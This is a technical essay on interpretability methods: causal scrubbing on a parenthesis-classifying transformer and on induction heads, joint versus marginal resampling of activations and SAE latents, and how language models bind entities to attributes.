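In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. The transformer classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, such as (()), or unbalanced, such as )(. It was 99.99% accurate on randomly generated strings, about 26% of which were balanced.

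Earlier work led the researchers to think that the network used two tests. The count test checks that the string begins with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The suffix test checks, for every position, that opening parentheses don't outnumber closing ones from there to the end. A string is balanced if it passes both. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 (numbered from zero) carry the result of the count test, and head 2.1 carries the result of the suffix test.

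They ran each version of the hypothesis on 2,000 scrubbed inputs, drawn from 100,000 strings, and converted the loss into a percentage:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The original loss was 0.0003. The shuffled loss, measured after randomly reassigning the correct answers among the strings, was 4.30. A hypothesis therefore scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if the scrubbed network's answers are unrelated to the correct ones.

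An early version left out the requirement that the string begin with an opening parenthesis, and it recovered 88% of the loss. Adding the requirement raised this to 93% and halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. The 88% score alone was not enough to show that something was missing, because strings with equal counts usually pass the fuller test too, so most donors were suitable even under the wrong rule. If two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish them.

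The researchers then specified where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information. Head 0.0 appears to compute the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end, and its output at the first parenthesis would supply the count. This version recovered 88%. Replacing head 0.0's output with its value on a random string still recovered 84%, so the claim about this head accounted for only four points of the score. The score stayed at 88% when they kept only the part of the output predictable from the proportion and freely resampled the rest.

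### Why separate positions made the network answer "unbalanced"

Head 2.1 was harder to explain. It reads the residual stream at every position and supposedly detects whether the suffix test fails at any of them. To test this, the researchers gave each position its own donor, which had to match the string chosen for head 2.1 in whether the suffix test passed at that position. The loss recovered fell to 77%. Nearly all the increase in loss came from balanced strings, where the loss was 3.61, because the scrubbed network usually classified them as unbalanced.

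The cause was a small error in the hypothesis, which separate sampling magnified. Some strings pass the suffix test at a position but still produce a sign of imbalance there, because head 0.0 also attends somewhat to earlier parentheses. One such sign can be enough to make head 2.1 signal a failure. A balanced string has no failures at any position, but with up to 40 independent donors, at least one is likely to bring in a misleading sign.

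The researchers improved the hypothesis by adjusting the proportion to include head 0.0's attention to earlier positions. The adjusted suffix test gives the same result as the original on any string with equal counts, so the algorithm still classifies every string correctly. But the adjusted test selects donors that better match what the network computes, and the loss recovered rose to 84%.

The residual stream entering the last layer is the sum of five terms: the initial token vectors, the outputs of the first two attention layers, and the outputs of the first two feedforward networks. In another variation of the unadjusted test, the researchers divided these terms into groups and used a separate donor for each group at each position.

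| Version of the hypothesis for head 2.1 | Donors per position | Loss, with standard error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suffix test | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% |
| Original suffix test, terms in two groups | 2 | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 81% |
| Original suffix test, terms in four groups | 4 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 84% |
| Adjusted suffix test | 1 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% |

Splitting the terms lowered the loss by almost exactly as much as correcting the suffix test did. This was unexpected, because splitting makes a hypothesis more specific, which should raise the loss or leave it unchanged. Chan and colleagues think separate donors sometimes obscured the misleading sign of imbalance. Values from separate donors can partly cancel, as in the earlier additive example with positively correlated units.

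A simple model shows why separate sampling can have opposite effects across positions and across terms. Suppose that a misleading sign consists of two terms, each harmless alone, and that 10% of donors have both terms while the rest have neither. Head 2.1 signals a failure if both terms are present at any of 40 positions.

| Sampling | Chance of a false report |
|---|---|
| One donor for all positions, with the sign present at every position or at none | 10% |
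| Separate positions, both terms from the same donor | 99% |
| Separate positions and separate terms | 33% |

Sampling positions separately gives the sign 40 chances to appear, while sampling terms separately usually breaks it up. The score can therefore rise or fall depending on which relation the experimenter breaks, even though the hypothesis about the suffix test stays the same.

The comparison between one and four donors changes more than whether resampling is joint or marginal. In both split versions, one group contained the initial token vectors and the output of the second attention layer, and its donor no longer had to agree on the suffix test. The step from two groups to four is a cleaner comparison, because it only gives separate donors to three terms, and those donors must all still agree on the test. That step lowered the loss by 0.12, about 1.7 standard errors if the two runs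 were independent, so it is weaker evidence than the total fall of 0.28.

Chan and colleagues also found that the loss in the two-group version rose when the second attention layer's output came from the same donor at all positions. They therefore kept the positions separate in both split versions, so that they could measure the effect of separating the terms without also measuring the effect of joining the positions.

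The researchers concluded that the improvement from splitting the terms was not legitimate. A hypothesis that permits a separate donor for each term also permits the same donor for all of them. If the hypothesis were correct, neither choice would raise the loss much, so the higher loss with a shared donor is still evidence against it. They propose adding an adversary who can require terms to share a donor whenever the hypothesis allows it. In this experiment, the adversary would require one donor per position, which would return the score to 77%.

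### Worse than a constant guess

When the researchers combined their explanation of head 2.0 with the adjusted suffix test for head 2.1, the loss was 1.22 and the loss recovered was 72%. Testing the two explanations separately gave losses of 0.53 and 0.68, which add up to nearly the same amount. A single run of the combined test could use up to 51 inputs: four each for heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1, and one for everything else.

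A score of 72% may sound high, but a program that ignored the string would do better. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, it could always give "balanced" a probability of 0.26, for a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573

This constant guess recovers about 87% of the loss on the researchers' scale. All four versions in the table for head 2.1 recover less, as does the final hypothesis.

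This is possible because the scale's zero point represents confident answers assigned to the wrong strings, rather than ignorance. The original network gives every answer with near certainty, and logarithmic loss is very high for confident mistakes. Scrubbing preserves much of this confidence, so a few mistakes can raise the average loss above that of giving an uncertain answer every time. The final scrubbed network was still more accurate than always answering "unbalanced", at 82% versus 74%. The researchers later acknowledged that they should have included the constant guess. They expected that rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs to make them less confident would bring the loss well below 0.573, but did not report testing this.

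### Scrubbing the inputs to induction heads

Chan and colleagues also studied a language model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no feedforward networks. Two heads in the second layer appeared to be induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text that now ends in "Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "urs" and raises the probability of "ley".

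An attention head does this by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, then copying information from the value vectors at the best matches. In the standard account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. The key at "ley" therefore contains "urs", which matches the query at the current "urs", and the value contains "ley". The hypothesis was that keys depend only on this previous-token head, while queries and values depend only on the tokens at their own positions.

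The researchers tested the three paths separately and then together, on tokens after which induction tends to be useful. When they replaced the induction heads' entire outputs with those from another text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by the share of this 0.053 increase it avoided, so the percentages aren't comparable with those for parentheses.

| Information from the current text that the hypothesis preserves | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
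|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the standard account requires | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full outputs of four first-layer heads for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For three of those heads, only what they would output if they attended to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

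When the researchers scrubbed each path alone, the first version lost 49 points for queries, 21 for keys and 10 for values. These losses add up to 80 points, but it lost only 65 when all three paths were scrubbed together. Some overlap is unsurprising, because a bad query can already make the head attend to the wrong position, which leaves less for a bad key to damage. In the last row, the separate losses add up to 15 points and the combined loss is 14.

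The revisions also showed that three first-layer heads depend on a relation between their attention patterns, which determine how much they read from each position, and the tokens they read. These heads attend to every copy of the current token. On a text containing "Democratic" several times, for example, one of them attended to all the copies. In the second and third versions, the first-layer heads took their attention patterns from another text but read tokens from the current one. This worked badly for the three heads because the other text had its repeated words in different places, so its patterns made them read unrelated tokens.

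Attending to several copies of a token has the same effect in the first layer as attending to one. The researchers could therefore replace each of the three heads with a simplified version that always attends to the current token, and resample only the difference between its real and simplified outputs. This gave the 86% in the last row. They later raised the combined score to 89% by allowing for cases where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after the word "a" or at a full stop.

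Unlike the parenthesis tests, these experiments paired each text with a single donor text and used it for every replacement. Keeping the same pairs in all the experiments made comparisons less noisy. Because each text had only one donor, the replaced parts of the queries and keys came from the same text and could still match each other. Chan and colleagues didn't report a version with separate donor texts for queries and keys, so these scores don't show how much the induction heads' performance depended on that match.

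### False hypotheses with perfect scores

An unchanged loss doesn't prove a hypothesis correct, because scrubbing can remove something harmful as well as something useful. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the logit of the right token, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head predicts the correct total of 10, although it omits the other two contributions. Splitting a noise term into two parts with separate donors can also hide an omission. The split reduces the variance of the noise, which lowers the loss and can offset the increase from leaving out a useful component.

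Donors can supply information that the network doesn't have. *Causal scrubbing* describes a game in which a model guesses the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Declining to answer scores 0, so the model guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones. If the two kinds of round are equally common, it averages 0.25 points.

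Now consider the false hypothesis that the model computes the correct answer in hard rounds. For each hard round, scrubbing selects a donor whose value in the interpretation equals that correct answer. Half of these donors are easy rounds in which the model guessed that bit. In hard rounds, the scrubbed model therefore gives the right answer half of the time and declines otherwise, earning an average of 5 points. Its average in easy rounds falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but its overall average rises to about 2.6, more than ten times the original.

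Researchers have since built small programs in which errors cancel exactly. One program should output 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, but it copies the first bit instead. If the four possible inputs are equally common, it is wrong on half of them. Under the false hypothesis that only the second bit matters, scrubbing replaces the first bit at random. The program is still wrong half of the time, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing the errors on each input reveals the problem, because the original error was always 0 or 1, but the average error after scrubbing is 0.5 on every input.

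Another program adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, and a false hypothesis treats it as irrelevant. Replacing it at random leaves the error at 2 half of the time, lowers it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. These changes cancel, so the average error is still 2. They would not cancel if the loss were squared error, which would rise from 4 to 6 on average.

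Both of these programs perform poorly before scrubbing, so scrubbing can improve some answers while making others worse. But even a perfect program can match a hypothesis that misdescribes its steps. For positive numbers, checking whether 1/a is less than 1/b always gives the same result as checking whether a is greater than b. If the interpretation treats the whole comparison as one node, scrubbing cannot show which calculation the program performs.

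The adversary that Chan and colleagues proposed for the parenthesis network could catch many such cancellations. In general, the adversary submits a second hypothesis, and the experimenter makes only the replacements that both hypotheses permit. If this changes the loss substantially, the original hypothesis omitted something that matters. For the program that copies the first bit, the adversary could forbid replacements whenever the second bit is 0. The program is always right on those inputs, so its error there stays at 0, while random replacement still gives an error of 0.5 on the others. The average error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which shows that the original hypothesis is false.

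This remedy has an unsolved problem. The adversary may need to rewrite the network as a different graph that computes the same function. The new graph may share no nodes with the original, which leaves no obvious way to combine the two hypotheses. According to *Causal scrubbing*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it.

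### Later doubts about the scores

A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote about the scores in a comment under *Causal scrubbing*, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. The actual scores could mean that an explanation was mostly right with some details missing, or too incomplete to be useful. The researcher suggested using the score to search for explanations, but judging those explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail.

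In a later review on the same page, Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team, wrote that the work mainly contributed negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon such research within months. Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for. Shlegeris thought other researchers had seldom adopted it partly because it was inconvenient to implement and made their explanations look bad. One reader replied that some explanations do pass. The reader had applied causal scrubbing to a published account of how a small network performs modular arithmetic, and it held up well.

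## Which units are resampled, and what experiments found

Marginal resampling removes the dependence between units, so its effect depends on which units the experimenter chooses. Suppose A and B are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees describes the same activations with two other units, U = (A + B)/√2 and V = (A − B)/√2, which have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The covariance of U and V is (Var(A) − Var(B))/2 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent. Giving U and V separate donors therefore produces the same distribution of activations as giving them a single donor. Giving A and B separate donors removes their correlation and changes the variances of U and V to 1.

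In the earlier example, the average of the readout |A − B| depends on which units have separate donors. It is 0.50 under joint resampling and rises to 1.13 when A and B have separate donors, but it stays at 0.50 when U and V have separate donors instead. "Destroying the correlations" in a layer therefore has no definite meaning until the experimenter specifies which units keep their own values.

Whether a readout contains an interaction also depends on the units. The product AB equals (U² − V²)/2, so a readout that multiplies A and B only adds up separate contributions from U and V. For any quadratic readout, with second derivatives hᵢⱼ and covariances Cᵢⱼ, the gap in expected output can be written as

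gap = ½ (Σ hᵢⱼCᵢⱼ − Σ hᵢᵢCᵢᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all i and j and the second only over single units. The first sum is the same however the axes are rotated, but the second is not. For the readout AB, the first sum is 1.6. The second is 0 for A and B, which gives a gap of 0.8, and 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 for U and V, which gives a gap of 0.

Joint resampling avoids this problem when the resampled set covers the whole space, because it replaces the same vector whichever axes are used. The choice of units then affects only marginal resampling.

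### Neurons, heads, principal components and latents

Feedforward neurons are a less arbitrary choice of unit than individual coordinates of the residual stream. The nonlinear function in a feedforward network acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the computation. Later layers apply matrices to the residual stream, so rotating those matrices could largely undo a rotation of the stream.

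| Unit | What determines the units | What survives when each unit has its own donor |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward neuron | The nonlinear function | Each neuron's own distribution |
| Attention head's output | The architecture | Relations among the numbers in one head's output |
| Principal component | Covariances over a dataset | Every covariance between the original activations |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | The training of a second network | How often each latent is active, and how strongly |

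Principal components are rotated axes along which activations are uncorrelated, and the first captures as much variance as possible. U and V are the principal components of A and B. Resampling principal components separately preserves all linear correlation between the units and removes only the dependence that covariances don't measure. In the example where B was the square of A, the two units are already uncorrelated, so they are their own principal components. Resampling them from separate donors still removes 1 bit of total correlation.

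Principal components can also hide a relation completely. For the two signs that were always equal, one component is proportional to their sum and the other to their difference, which is always zero. The relation between the signs is now a constant value of one component, which resampling cannot change. Resampling the components separately therefore keeps the signs equal, so the test cannot detect that a readout that multiplies them depends on their agreement.

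Latents raise a further difficulty because there are usually more of them than dimensions. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 have 3,072 latents for 768 dimensions and keep 64 latents active on each token. If every latent had its own donor, the average number of active latents would still be 64, but it would vary between tokens with a standard deviation of nearly 8. The autoencoder's own rule for choosing active latents therefore creates some of the dependence that marginal resampling would remove.

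### Building activations out of latents

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-2 small responds to artificial combinations of latents as it does to real activations. They took real activations from near the beginning of the model, at the last token of ten-token prompts. They moved each activation towards a target in 100 equal steps and measured how far the activations after the final layer moved. These final activations typically changed little at first and then changed abruptly. For each of 1,000 such paths, they recorded the step at which the change was fastest.

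The targets were other real activations or points built in one of these ways:

- **Covariance-matched random points.** The researchers drew points from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.
- **Latents matched on sparsity.** They took the latents active in a real activation and replaced each with one of the ten latents closest to it in sparsity, meaning how often a latent is active. The new latent received the old one's value.
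- **Latents matched on sparsity and cosine similarity.** They first replaced the most active latent with one of similar sparsity at a typical angle to it. They then chose the other latents so that each had the same cosine similarity to the new top latent as its predecessor had to the old one.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. For each kind of target, the researchers measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of its recorded steps and that for real targets. The gap is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It is a distance between patterns of response and does not measure how close the points are to real activations in activation space.

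| Target | Distance from real targets, fixed step length | Distance from real targets, steps scaled to the path |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance-matched random points | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Latents matched on sparsity | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched on sparsity and cosine similarity | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Latents chosen at random | 0.39 | 0.19 |

The covariance-matched points are similar to marginally resampled principal components, since both keep every covariance and discard other dependence. GPT-2 responded to them quite differently than to real activations, with the fastest change at step 52 on average, compared with step 41 for real activations. So matching the covariances isn't enough to make the model respond to a point as it does to a real activation. But the Gaussian points also lose the shape of each component's own distribution, so the lost dependence may not explain the whole difference.

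Giglemiani and colleagues conclude from the fixed-step results that an activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents" and that the relations among its latents matter. The last column weakens that argument. Matching latents only on sparsity produced more distant targets, which take more steps to reach when the step length is fixed. When every path took exactly 100 steps from start to target, most of the advantage of matching cosine similarity disappeared, and latents chosen at random came closer to real activations than either matched construction.

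A second experiment started from the artificial points and moved towards random ones. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes hardly affect the final layer. The points matched on cosine similarity had much weaker plateaus, about as weak as those of the covariance-matched points, and the points matched only on sparsity had the weakest. Autoencoder errors probably don't explain the difference, since the autoencoder's reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus.

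Giglemiani and colleagues made each artificial activation by keeping the number of active latents and their values from one real activation, but assigning those values to different latents. Marginal resampling would instead keep each latent's own distribution and change which values occur together. The study controlled for angles between latents, but left for future work which latents tend to be active together, the dependence that marginal resampling would remove.

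*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) controls that dependence directly, though in artificial data. It generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions to test whether autoencoders can recover the features. For each activation, it draws correlated Gaussian numbers, one per feature, and switches on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. The thresholds determine how often each feature is active, and the correlations which features tend to be active together. Setting the correlations to zero is the counterpart of marginal resampling.

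Their benchmark also includes dependences that separate donors would break. For example, a "golden retriever" feature can be active only if the "dog" feature is, and the "dog" and "bird" features can be mutually exclusive. No language model processes these activations, so the benchmark gives no evidence about whether activating "golden retriever" without "dog" would disrupt one.

### Latents that cancel one another

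Two autoencoders can reconstruct the same activations equally well from different latents, and marginal resampling then has different effects in each. Delisle and Tan show how with a mathematical construction. Suppose that an activation lies entirely along the first principal component, PC1. One autoencoder could represent it with a single latent along PC1. Another could use two latents, one pointing 60 degrees to each side of PC1. To represent an activation of length 10, both of these latents must have a value of 10. Each then contributes 5 along PC1 and about 8.7 perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts cancel because they point in opposite directions.

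If both latents take their values from a donor of length 6, both are 6 and their sideways parts still cancel. If one takes the value 10 and the other 6 from separate donors, the result has length 8 along PC1 and about 3.5 sideways, where no real activation lies. The autoencoder with a single latent has no such relation to break. A large joint-marginal difference for the pair would therefore reflect how the second autoencoder divided up the activation, and would not be evidence that the language model uses two separate quantities.

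Real autoencoders do something similar because of massive activations, a few extremely large values that language models produce at certain tokens. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, these values put 70–99.9% of the variance along PC1. Autoencoders trained from different starting points rebuilt PC1 from different latents, whose sideways parts largely cancelled. To measure the cancellation, Delisle and Tan divided the total squared size of the separate sideways contributions by the squared size of their sum. The ratio was between 1.9 and 457 for latents partly aligned with PC1, and about 0.9 to 1 for random sets of latents.

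Ablating these latents did damage mostly by breaking cancellation. In GPT-2, zeroing the 50 most important latents one at a time raised the loss by a total of 4.83. Removing only their sideways parts, again one at a time, left PC1 intact and still raised the loss by a total of 4.71. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the sideways parts one at a time gave a total of 5.07, but removing all 50 together raised the loss by only 1.98. Latents that cancel can be removed together with less harm than their separate effects suggest, although increases in loss this large may also not add up for other reasons.

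This helps explain why the replacement rule had such a large effect on how many of the top 50 latents were shared with another autoencoder when Delisle and Tan resampled single latents. A latent counts as shared if some latent in the other autoencoder points in a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The count therefore measures how reproducible the most important latents are, and only indirectly how much damage resampling does. The final column below comes from autoencoders they trained with PC1 removed from the activations and restored afterwards.

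| Model | Variance along PC1 | Top 50 shared, any value | Top 50 shared, zeros left alone | Top 50 shared, any value, PC1 kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 4.0% | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 8.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0% | 52.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 94.5% |

Leaving zeros unchanged also preserves which latents are active together. The average GPT-2 latent is inactive on about 98% of tokens, so a value drawn from all tokens is usually zero. The unrestricted rule therefore resembles zero ablation, under which 5.5% of the top 50 were shared. It often switches off one latent in a cancelling group and leaves the others on. Replacing a positive value with another positive value probably preserves much of the cancellation, which would keep latents in such groups from dominating the ranking.

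In Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 is less dominant, the rule made no difference. In the other three models, keeping PC1 separate also raised sharing under the unrestricted rule, so neither the rule nor the choice of units alone explains the low figures.

The training objective can change the units too. Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the size of the latents' values, which favours single latents aligned with the activation over groups that cancel. On GPT-2, the penalty raised the shared proportion of the top 50 under zero ablation from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error and the number of active latents changed by less than 1%. An experimenter who resamples latents should therefore repeat the test on more than one autoencoder, because a joint-marginal difference that appears with only one probably reflects how that autoencoder divides the activation.

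### Re-pairing inhibition with excitation

Some networks are designed with two groups of units that have different roles. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers built from model neurons with branching dendrites, the parts of a neuron that receive its inputs. Each layer had 64 excitatory and 16 inhibitory neurons, and both groups received the previous layer's output. The inhibitory neurons acted on the excitatory ones, and only the excitatory neurons sent signals onwards.

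The researchers compared two rules for combining excitation E with inhibition I. For an outermost branch, the rules are

additive: E − I

shunting: E / (1 + E + I)

Both rules then pass their result through an S-shaped function. Under the shunting rule, the effect of raising E depends on I even before that function is applied, because the result's mixed second derivative, (E − I − 1)/(1 + E + I)³, is zero only where E = I + 1. Under the additive rule, this derivative is zero everywhere, so any interaction must come from the S-shaped function or from later layers.

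To test whether networks relied on the pairing of excitation and inhibition, Safaai and colleagues replaced the output of one layer's inhibitory neurons with their output on another image of the same class. All 16 inhibitory values came from the same image, so the relations among them stayed intact. The replacement broke their relation to the excitation evoked by the current image, except for the part explained by the shared class. The researchers averaged results over five random pairings in each of ten five-layer networks per rule.

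No separate joint condition is necessary here. The excitation entering a layer and the inhibition within it together determine everything that later layers receive. Taking both from the same donor image would therefore be like jointly resampling the whole layer within a class, which leaves average accuracy unchanged. So the accuracy lost by replacing only the inhibition is the within-class joint-marginal difference between the two blocks, measured in accuracy.

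| Position of the replaced inhibitory neurons | Rule with the larger loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| First layer | Shunting |
| Later layers | Additive |

Removing the inhibitory output lowered accuracy much more than re-pairing it did, and brought both kinds of network close to the 10% expected from guessing. Inhibition typical of the class was therefore enough for a good part of the networks' performance.

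The later-layer result shows that the size of the loss is not a reliable guide to the integration rule. The additive rule has no interaction between E and I at the branch, yet those networks depended more on the pairing near the output. One possible reason is that re-pairing increases the variance of E − I if excitation and inhibition rise together across images of the same class, as in the earlier example of a sum of two negatively correlated units. The S-shaped function and later layers could also make the pairing matter.

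The size of the effect depends on which signals an experimenter replaces. In single-layer networks, Safaai and colleagues set all the outermost branches to their average outputs. Accuracy fell by 26.1 percentage points with shunting and by only 1.2 with addition. This mean ablation tests whether the network uses the way those branches' outputs vary from image to image, so the results cannot be compared directly with those from re-pairing.

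Safaai and colleagues also tested whether the networks' answers followed the replacement signal, which a loss of accuracy alone does not show. The networks classified characters from 47 classes, and a cue set how far they had to shift their answer along the list of classes. The researchers presented one cue but gave the second layer the inhibition that the next cue evoked for the same image. The additive network gave the answer for that next cue in 15.0% of trials, compared with 1.4% for the shunting network. Guessing would produce that answer in about 2% of trials.

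These two networks differed in their training settings as well as their rules. A shunting network with a different activation function and other settings followed the donor cue much more than 1.4% of the time, while an additive network trained with the main shunting network's settings rarely followed it. The local rule evidently does not determine how a trained network uses inhibition.

### Swapping one or both members of a bound pair

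Language models offer a clearer case in which a match between two activations carries the information. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, a model has to use the pairing of people with countries, which the four names alone don't determine. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models add a binding vector to each activation. Under this proposal, the vectors mark Alice and France as the first pair and Bob and Thailand as the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose mark matches his.

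The experiments used LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta. To estimate the difference between the two marks, Feng and Steinhardt averaged activations over 500 samples and subtracted the average for the first position from the average for the second. They did this separately for people and countries. Adding the difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's swaps their marks without changing the countries. They held the other activations in the text fixed so the change couldn't spread to them before the model processed the question.

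| Marks exchanged | Accuracy, question about the first person | Accuracy, question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Both, using random vectors of the same size | 97% | 100% |

Guessing between two countries would give 50% accuracy, so an accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city, as it should if it follows the marks. Exchanging both sets of marks changes every activation that either one-sided exchange changes, but it restores the match and almost all of the accuracy, so general damage to the activations cannot explain the results.

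The results of these exchanges can be used to calculate what resampling the marks would do, though the exchanges are not themselves resampling. Suppose an experimenter exchanges the people's marks on a random half of the runs, and the countries' marks on a random half. If the two halves are always the same runs, as under joint resampling, accuracy for the first person averages 98%. If the halves are chosen independently, as under marginal resampling, it averages 49%, the mean of the first four rows of the table. The joint-marginal difference is therefore 49 percentage points, and it is about the same for the second person. Exchanging only the people's marks or only the countries' marks lowers accuracy more than marginal resampling would, because it reverses the match on every run instead of on half of them.

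The result depends on treating the mark as a unit separate from the name. In another experiment, Feng and Steinhardt replaced whole activations with those from a text about two other people and two other countries. When they replaced only the first country, the model gave the new country's capital as the first person's home. When they also replaced the first person, the model gave that capital for the new person and no clear answer for the original one. Replacing only the country did not break the binding, because the first country in the other text had the same mark as the first country in the current text.

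The mark at a given position is the same in every text, so resampling whole activations from matching positions never changes it. An experimenter could therefore give every person and country a separate donor and find almost no disruption beyond the change of names, even if the model uses the relation. Testing the relation requires a donor from the other position or a direction that isolates the mark. The scrubbing of induction heads also left a match of this kind intact, because the queries and keys came from one donor text.

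The size of the mismatch also matters. In the smaller LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the two pairs' marks and added new marks built from combinations of the original vectors. Accuracy was near 50% when the two new marks were close together and consistently high when they were far apart. This meets Shea's requirement that if a relation comes in degrees, its effect should vary with the degree. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that certain attention heads compare the marks, since attention scores could measure how similar two marks are.

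The marks can carry over from one kind of text to another. With three pairs of people and countries, accuracy was 88% using the original differences between marks. Replacing these with differences estimated from a task about fruit gave 80%, and differences from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, while random vectors gave about 30%. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism instead of binding vectors.

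*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identifies a principal component of the activations that encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear. Moving activations along this component makes the model swap which attributes it assigns to which entities. The component is a useful unit here because it isolates a quantity the model uses, regardless of how it correlates with other components.

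In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied longer texts in which each entity has several attributes, such as a person's birthplace and current home. In the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found a plane with one direction for the entity's position and one for the relation's. They moved an attribute's activation across this plane and asked the model questions. The model's score for the attribute was highest in the cell that matched the question and fell smoothly with distance from that cell. Disturbing attributes' activations within the plane sharply lowered accuracy, while similar disturbances in random directions had little effect.

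Dai and colleagues also changed the other side of the match by shifting the position encoded in the question from one entity or relation to the next. This lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer at the new position. Each of these interventions moved only one side. The shift towards a predicted answer is good evidence that the model compares the two sides. Moving both sides by the same amount would be a stronger test, because accuracy should then recover, as it did when Feng and Steinhardt exchanged both sets of marks.

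### Several matches at once

Most of Feng and Steinhardt's swaps involved only two pairs, and a single mark for position is less reliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They replaced the residual stream at the last token, which holds the information the model needs to find the answer, with its value on a second prompt. They designed each pair of prompts so that different ways of finding the answer would lead to different words.

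In one example, the original prompt links Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The second links Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann, so its answer is "pie". After the replacement, the model could give any of these answers:

| What the imported activation matches | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Position: Ann came second in the other prompt | Jam |
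| The name in the question: Ann | Ale |
| The answer itself: pie | Pie |

In lists of 20 groups of names and objects, position largely controlled the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour, because the position signal was spread over neighbouring groups and the name and answer signals had more influence. A model that combined all three signals predicted next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

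These results make it harder to choose which units to resample, because the last token's activation contains all three signals. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the signals together from one prompt, which resamples them jointly but can break each signal's match with the list still in the text. Taking each signal from a different prompt would test whether the model also depends on the signals agreeing with one another, and would require a direction in activation space for each signal.

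## Unnatural combinations of activations and how to control for them

Marginal resampling uses only values that each unit takes, but it may combine them in ways the network never does. Training fits the readout to ordinary activations and does little to constrain its response to other combinations. If the loss rises, the readout may have lost a relation that it uses, or it may be responding erratically to an unfamiliar combination. This is the main objection to treating the joint-marginal difference as evidence that a network relies on relations.

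Joint resampling controls for part of the problem. Joint and marginal resampling both separate the resampled units from the rest of the network, so both create unusual combinations between those units and the rest. Subtracting one loss from the other removes much of their effect on the comparison. Only marginal resampling creates unusual combinations among the resampled units. With 10 units and 1,000 inputs, it can produce up to 10³⁰ combinations, but at most 1,000 of them occur on the recorded inputs.

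A combination can be possible but unusual. If A and B are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, A is above 1 while B is below −1 on about one input in 18,000. After marginal resampling, this happens on one input in 40.

### A normalisation layer that changes scale

Transformers normalise activations before most of their computations. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of a layer's activations on the current input and divides by their standard deviation σ. Every unit in the layer therefore affects the scale of every other unit.

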